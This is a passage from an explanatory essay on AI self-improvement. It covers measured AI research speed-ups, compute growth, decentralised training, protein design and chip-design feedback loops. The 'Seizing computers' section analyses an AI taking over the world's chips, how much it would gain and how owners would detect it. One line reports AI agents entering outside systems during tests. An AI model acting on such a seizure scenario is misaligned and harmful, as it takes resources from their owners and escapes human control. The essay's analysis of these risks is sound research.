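These models assume that AI can do the whole job. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether it can in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both attempts. The sample is very small, and the graders had their own answers in mind. Still, the study tested open-ended research, while the usual benchmarks only cover narrow tasks where success is easy to check, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, explains.

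The result may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast in public models and getting harder to measure.

### A speed-up at one company

The evidence from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looks very different. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks.

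The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

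METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The evaluators also saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, which would be a valuable finding given the dispute about compute. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

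*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses METR's figures to estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

A speed-up of that size implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase needed to double overall progress. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, so software progress would have to be about two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy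 ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase in labour at about 12-fold.

These numbers agree more closely than we should expect, since one comes from a simple formula and the other from people's impressions of their own work. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt was sceptical of a much smaller claim. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that, on one reading, a fourfold gain would mean the AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. He thought it very unlikely that the company's models were that useful at the time.

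Tadepalli suggests that extra compute for experiments explains part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas also has a strong reason to give them more compute to test those ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if research compute hasn't changed, but only 4.2 times as much if it has doubled. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra compute is counted. He infers that extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is no firmer than METR's 80%, but it shows how much the estimate depends on research compute, which outsiders can't see.

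Other companies may not be seeing the same thing. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google's published notes on its Gemini 4 Argon model list the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

### How both results can be true

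AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal without being able to do research alone. Suppose engineering takes up 90% of a team's working time, and the other 10% goes to choosing questions, noticing that a result looks wrong and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the engineering almost instant, the team can finish ten times as many projects. An AI working alone could still fail at every one of those projects, because nobody would be doing the other 10%. That is roughly what happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents managed the engineering but produced research that the experts rejected.

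Real research has many more than two parts. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A company can gain a lot from the highly rated tasks and still need researchers for a few that are hard to automate. The evidence also covers different systems and goals. Anthropic's staff have access to unreleased models, and METR mainly measures performance on well-defined tasks, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents open-ended questions.

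In this illustration, people still have to do their 10% however fast the engineering gets, so the team can never be more than ten times as fast. The condition that r exceeds one applies only when research effort rises in step with the software, which requires AI to take over the remaining tasks as well. Anthropic's speed-up is weak evidence about r because it happened while people were still doing some of the work and the supply of chips was still growing.

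Lifland and colleagues think AI could soon do the remaining tasks. They all now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development, a company will probably have AI it would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations put this between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They were right to update, but a model that had so recently given the speed-up such low odds is a shaky basis for a forecast as precise as February.

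## An AI that gains more or better hardware

Yudkowsky's other two examples don't require any change to the AI's program. In one, the AI takes over computers that already exist. In the other, it works out how proteins fold and then builds far better computers. So far, AI has gained hardware mainly because people have bought more of it.

### Seizing computers

If an AI runs on 1% of the world's computers and can use whatever it has to double its share, it will hold all of them after fewer than seven doublings. Until then its multiplier would be well above one, but afterwards it would be zero, because there would be no computers left to take. An AI that took them all in one step would make the same total gain. Either way, the process stops unless the AI uses the captured machines to get something else, such as better software or new chips.

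Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). The count covers specialised AI chips from five large designers, so it leaves out home computers and phones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

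Most of these chips are in data centres owned by a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China.

AI agents entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases involving Anthropic's own models. It would be much harder for an AI to keep control of a large share of the world's chips for months, because the owners rent them to paying customers and would notice that they were being used for something else.

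The possible gain from taking over other machines has also shrunk. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used 176 graphics chips when it first beat a professional player in 2015, so a similar program could have gained enormously from capturing more hardware. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of all those running. An AI that started with OpenAI's chips and captured all the others would have about ten times as much computing power. If it started with only the largest single data centre, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, it would have about 50 times as much.

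Arbital's parent page describes a related danger, a "hardware overhang", that doesn't require the AI to seize more hardware. Developers might use a vast amount of hardware to get an early, inefficient AI working. The AI could then improve suddenly when it or its developers found a better way to use the same machines.

### What more compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve predictably with compute. They measured a model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of training data. Their 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model outperformed an earlier 280-billion-weight model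 with the same training compute, because they trained Chinchilla on far more text.

A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into ability. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a rougher but more intuitive measure. They estimate that in recent years a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about 1,000 times as much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. On that scale, a tenfold capture equals a third of a jump, and a 50-fold capture a little over half.

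That covers only training a bigger model. Since late 2024, companies have also trained models to reason at length before answering, so extra compute can improve an existing model's answers. It can also run more copies of that model. With ten times as many AI researchers, and the λ of 0.6 used earlier, software progress would be about four times as fast if experiments kept up. They might well do so, since the captured chips could also run experiments. This speedup is probably the most important way a single capture could lead to further gains.

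A count of operations may understate what newer chips can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Training on scattered machines

Copies of a finished model can run on separate machines with little contact between them, if each machine has enough memory. Training is harder to spread out. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and after every step all the groups combine their changes to the model's weights. This exchange is quick inside a data centre. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, it would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the whole training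 run would take 5,000 years.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found a way round much of this with DiLoCo, a method in which each group takes up to 500 steps alone before it shares anything. This cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality, though the loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the compute. Using a simple extrapolation, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster. Developers reduce traffic further by sending only the largest changes and rounding the numbers.

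Training over slow links worked better in 2026 than might be expected. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could join, though few people have those at home. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre in 2023. It did worse than LLaMA-2 on several other tests, though LLaMA-2 had almost twice as much training data.

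Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer to using whatever machines are online. They trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each held only a slice of the model, so nobody needed a card large enough for all of it. Per unit of compute, the network did 63% as much training as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

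Links between data centres are much faster. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method, which lets the other groups of chips carry on when one group slows down or fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for sixteen independent groups.

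In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Covenant-72B hardly narrows the gap. It used about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for the leading conventional runs, so the decentralised runs would catch up in a little over five years if both trends held.

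Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to find so many chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a 100-day training run on the scale of GPT-4. This limit applies less to an AI that had already seized the machines, since it wouldn't need volunteers, but it would have the problem of keeping control of those machines.

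### Buying compute

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI paid for this growth, and it was a larger multiple than the company could have gained at the end of 2025 by capturing every other AI chip in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, with money from customers and investors.

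Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, he estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

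Better models bring in more revenue, which companies spend on compute to train and run better models. This is a form of cognitive reinvestment. On a strict reading it falls outside the Arbital definition, because people still decide what to buy, but the returns have been fast and fairly consistent.

The leading AI companies' compute may not keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. For now, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% after five years. After that, they could only keep quadrupling their compute if total spending more than doubled each year, even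 with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output already seems to be growing much faster than supply.

### From protein folding to nanocomputers

The protein example goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. The steps are much the same as on Arbital's parent page, but in the chapter the AI gets people to make the first proteins, then uses them as crude tools to build better ones, working up to molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky offered this as one of many possible paths, to show that a very capable AI might not have to wait for human industry.

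In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's main blind test, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Some people had doubted that even a very capable AI could predict how proteins fold. In 1998 the computer scientists Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that folding is computationally intractable in the worst case, even in a much simplified model, but real proteins aren't worst cases.

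Yudkowsky was right that AI could solve the problem, but it took much less than he had imagined. AlphaFold is a specialised system. People designed it, trained it on structures biologists had worked out over decades, and decided what to do with the results. Its developers improved it a little by training it on its own predictions, but knowing the shape of a protein doesn't help anyone design a better neural network, and no self-improvement loop followed.

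AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and it does poorly on the many proteins that move between shapes or have no fixed one. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA, drugs and other molecules, but a predicted structure still doesn't show how well a protein will work.

Protein design has also advanced considerably. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature. Twenty years later it released RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins much as image generators produce pictures. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. In 2025, Chai Discovery tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets at least one antibody bound. Designers can now also make simple enzymes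 from scratch, though these are usually much slower than natural ones.

None of this is close to a nanocomputer. In 2022 Baker's group designed protein parts that fit together like an axle and a rotor, but only random molecular motion turns them. Molecular computers exist in a primitive form. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree used 130 strands of DNA to build one that found the square roots of four-bit numbers, and each calculation took hours. By late 2026, protein design had become a practical tool for medicine and chemistry, but nobody had shown how to get from designed proteins to computers that could compete with ordinary chips.

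### Is molecular manufacturing possible?

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed the route from proteins to molecular machines in a 1981 paper. He later turned to stiff, diamond-like machinery that would position reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he calculated that a mechanical computer with molecule-sized moving rods could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. An H100's peak rate is about 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per second per watt. Although an instruction isn't the same as an 8-bit operation, Drexler's computer would be thousands of times as efficient.

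Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assemblers couldn't work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold every atom involved, but there isn't room for that many "fingers", and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines didn't need such fingers. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, follows instructions and joins molecules reliably without them.

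Smalley gave a more troublesome answer in a published exchange of letters in 2003. He wrote that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so anything like them could make only the sorts of things living cells make, not steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his proposed machinery would work without water and rely on ordinary chemistry once the molecules were in position. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction. Ribosomes refute the claim that the whole idea is impossible, because they are molecular machines that build to instructions, but they don't show that machines can build hard materials or computers that way. Neither man had an experiment that could settle that question.

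The physicist Richard Jones made a different objection in *Soft Machines* (2004). Molecules constantly jostle and stick to one another, so rigid rods and gears may be the wrong design at that scale. Cells use soft parts that take advantage of the jostling. Drexler had allowed for thermal motion in his calculations and relied on stiff materials to keep the errors small, but that leaves the problem of making the stiff parts. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such systems might become, and recommended experiments. That still seems right, and an AI would also need to do the experiments, though it might speed them up.

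### AI that helps to design chips

Google already uses AI to improve the chips it runs AI on. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that could take engineers months. Google reported in 2024 that in three versions of its AI chips, AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter wiring than its engineers' layouts.

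Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues tested the published method in 2023 and found that older techniques often did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that the test had skipped the system's pretraining and used far less compute. Google's use of the layouts in real chips is good evidence that they work, but not that older techniques would have done worse.

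AlphaEvolve slightly shortened Gemini's training and removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. Its largest measured gain in hardware came from a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 0.7% of those would be 35,000. That is a useful gain from a few lines of code, but small compared with the growth Google gets from buying chips.

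Gemini runs on Google's chips, AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and AlphaEvolve has improved the chips, so the loop exists. But each round takes as long as a new generation of chips, and AI has contributed only a few per cent at a time.

### Three loops and three examples

Davidson and colleagues divide the ways AI could speed up its own progress into three feedback loops. They call their numbers very rough.

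| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

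They expect AI to take over software first, because it needs no physical work, and chip production last. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of total effort in hardware research yielded roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, a higher return than most estimates for software. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories. They estimate that the chance of acceleration rises to 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and to 90% if all three do. These odds assume that regulation, war and other human obstacles don't get in the way.

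Yudkowsky's first example, better cognitive software, corresponds to the software loop. Seizing computers doesn't match any of the loops, because it moves chips from one user to another without adding any. Nanocomputers would combine the chip technology and chip production loops, since the AI would need both a new kind of computer and a new way to make it.

They would also avoid the delays of ordinary factories, which Davidson and colleagues estimate would take about a year to make as many new AI chips as already exist. Arbital's parent page singles out molecular nanotechnology because its parts would move quickly and atoms are, in effect, an endless supply of perfect spare parts. Forethought's researchers don't rule out something similar in the long run. They point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in about a day, though a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

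Yudkowsky presents his examples as alternatives, but Davidson and colleagues think one loop could set off the next. In their fastest scenario, AI first improves its software at least a million-fold within months, then uses its new abilities to shorten the delays in making hardware. In a less smooth scenario, the software gains run out after about a thousand-fold, and AI that is already far above human level has to wait years for factories to be built.
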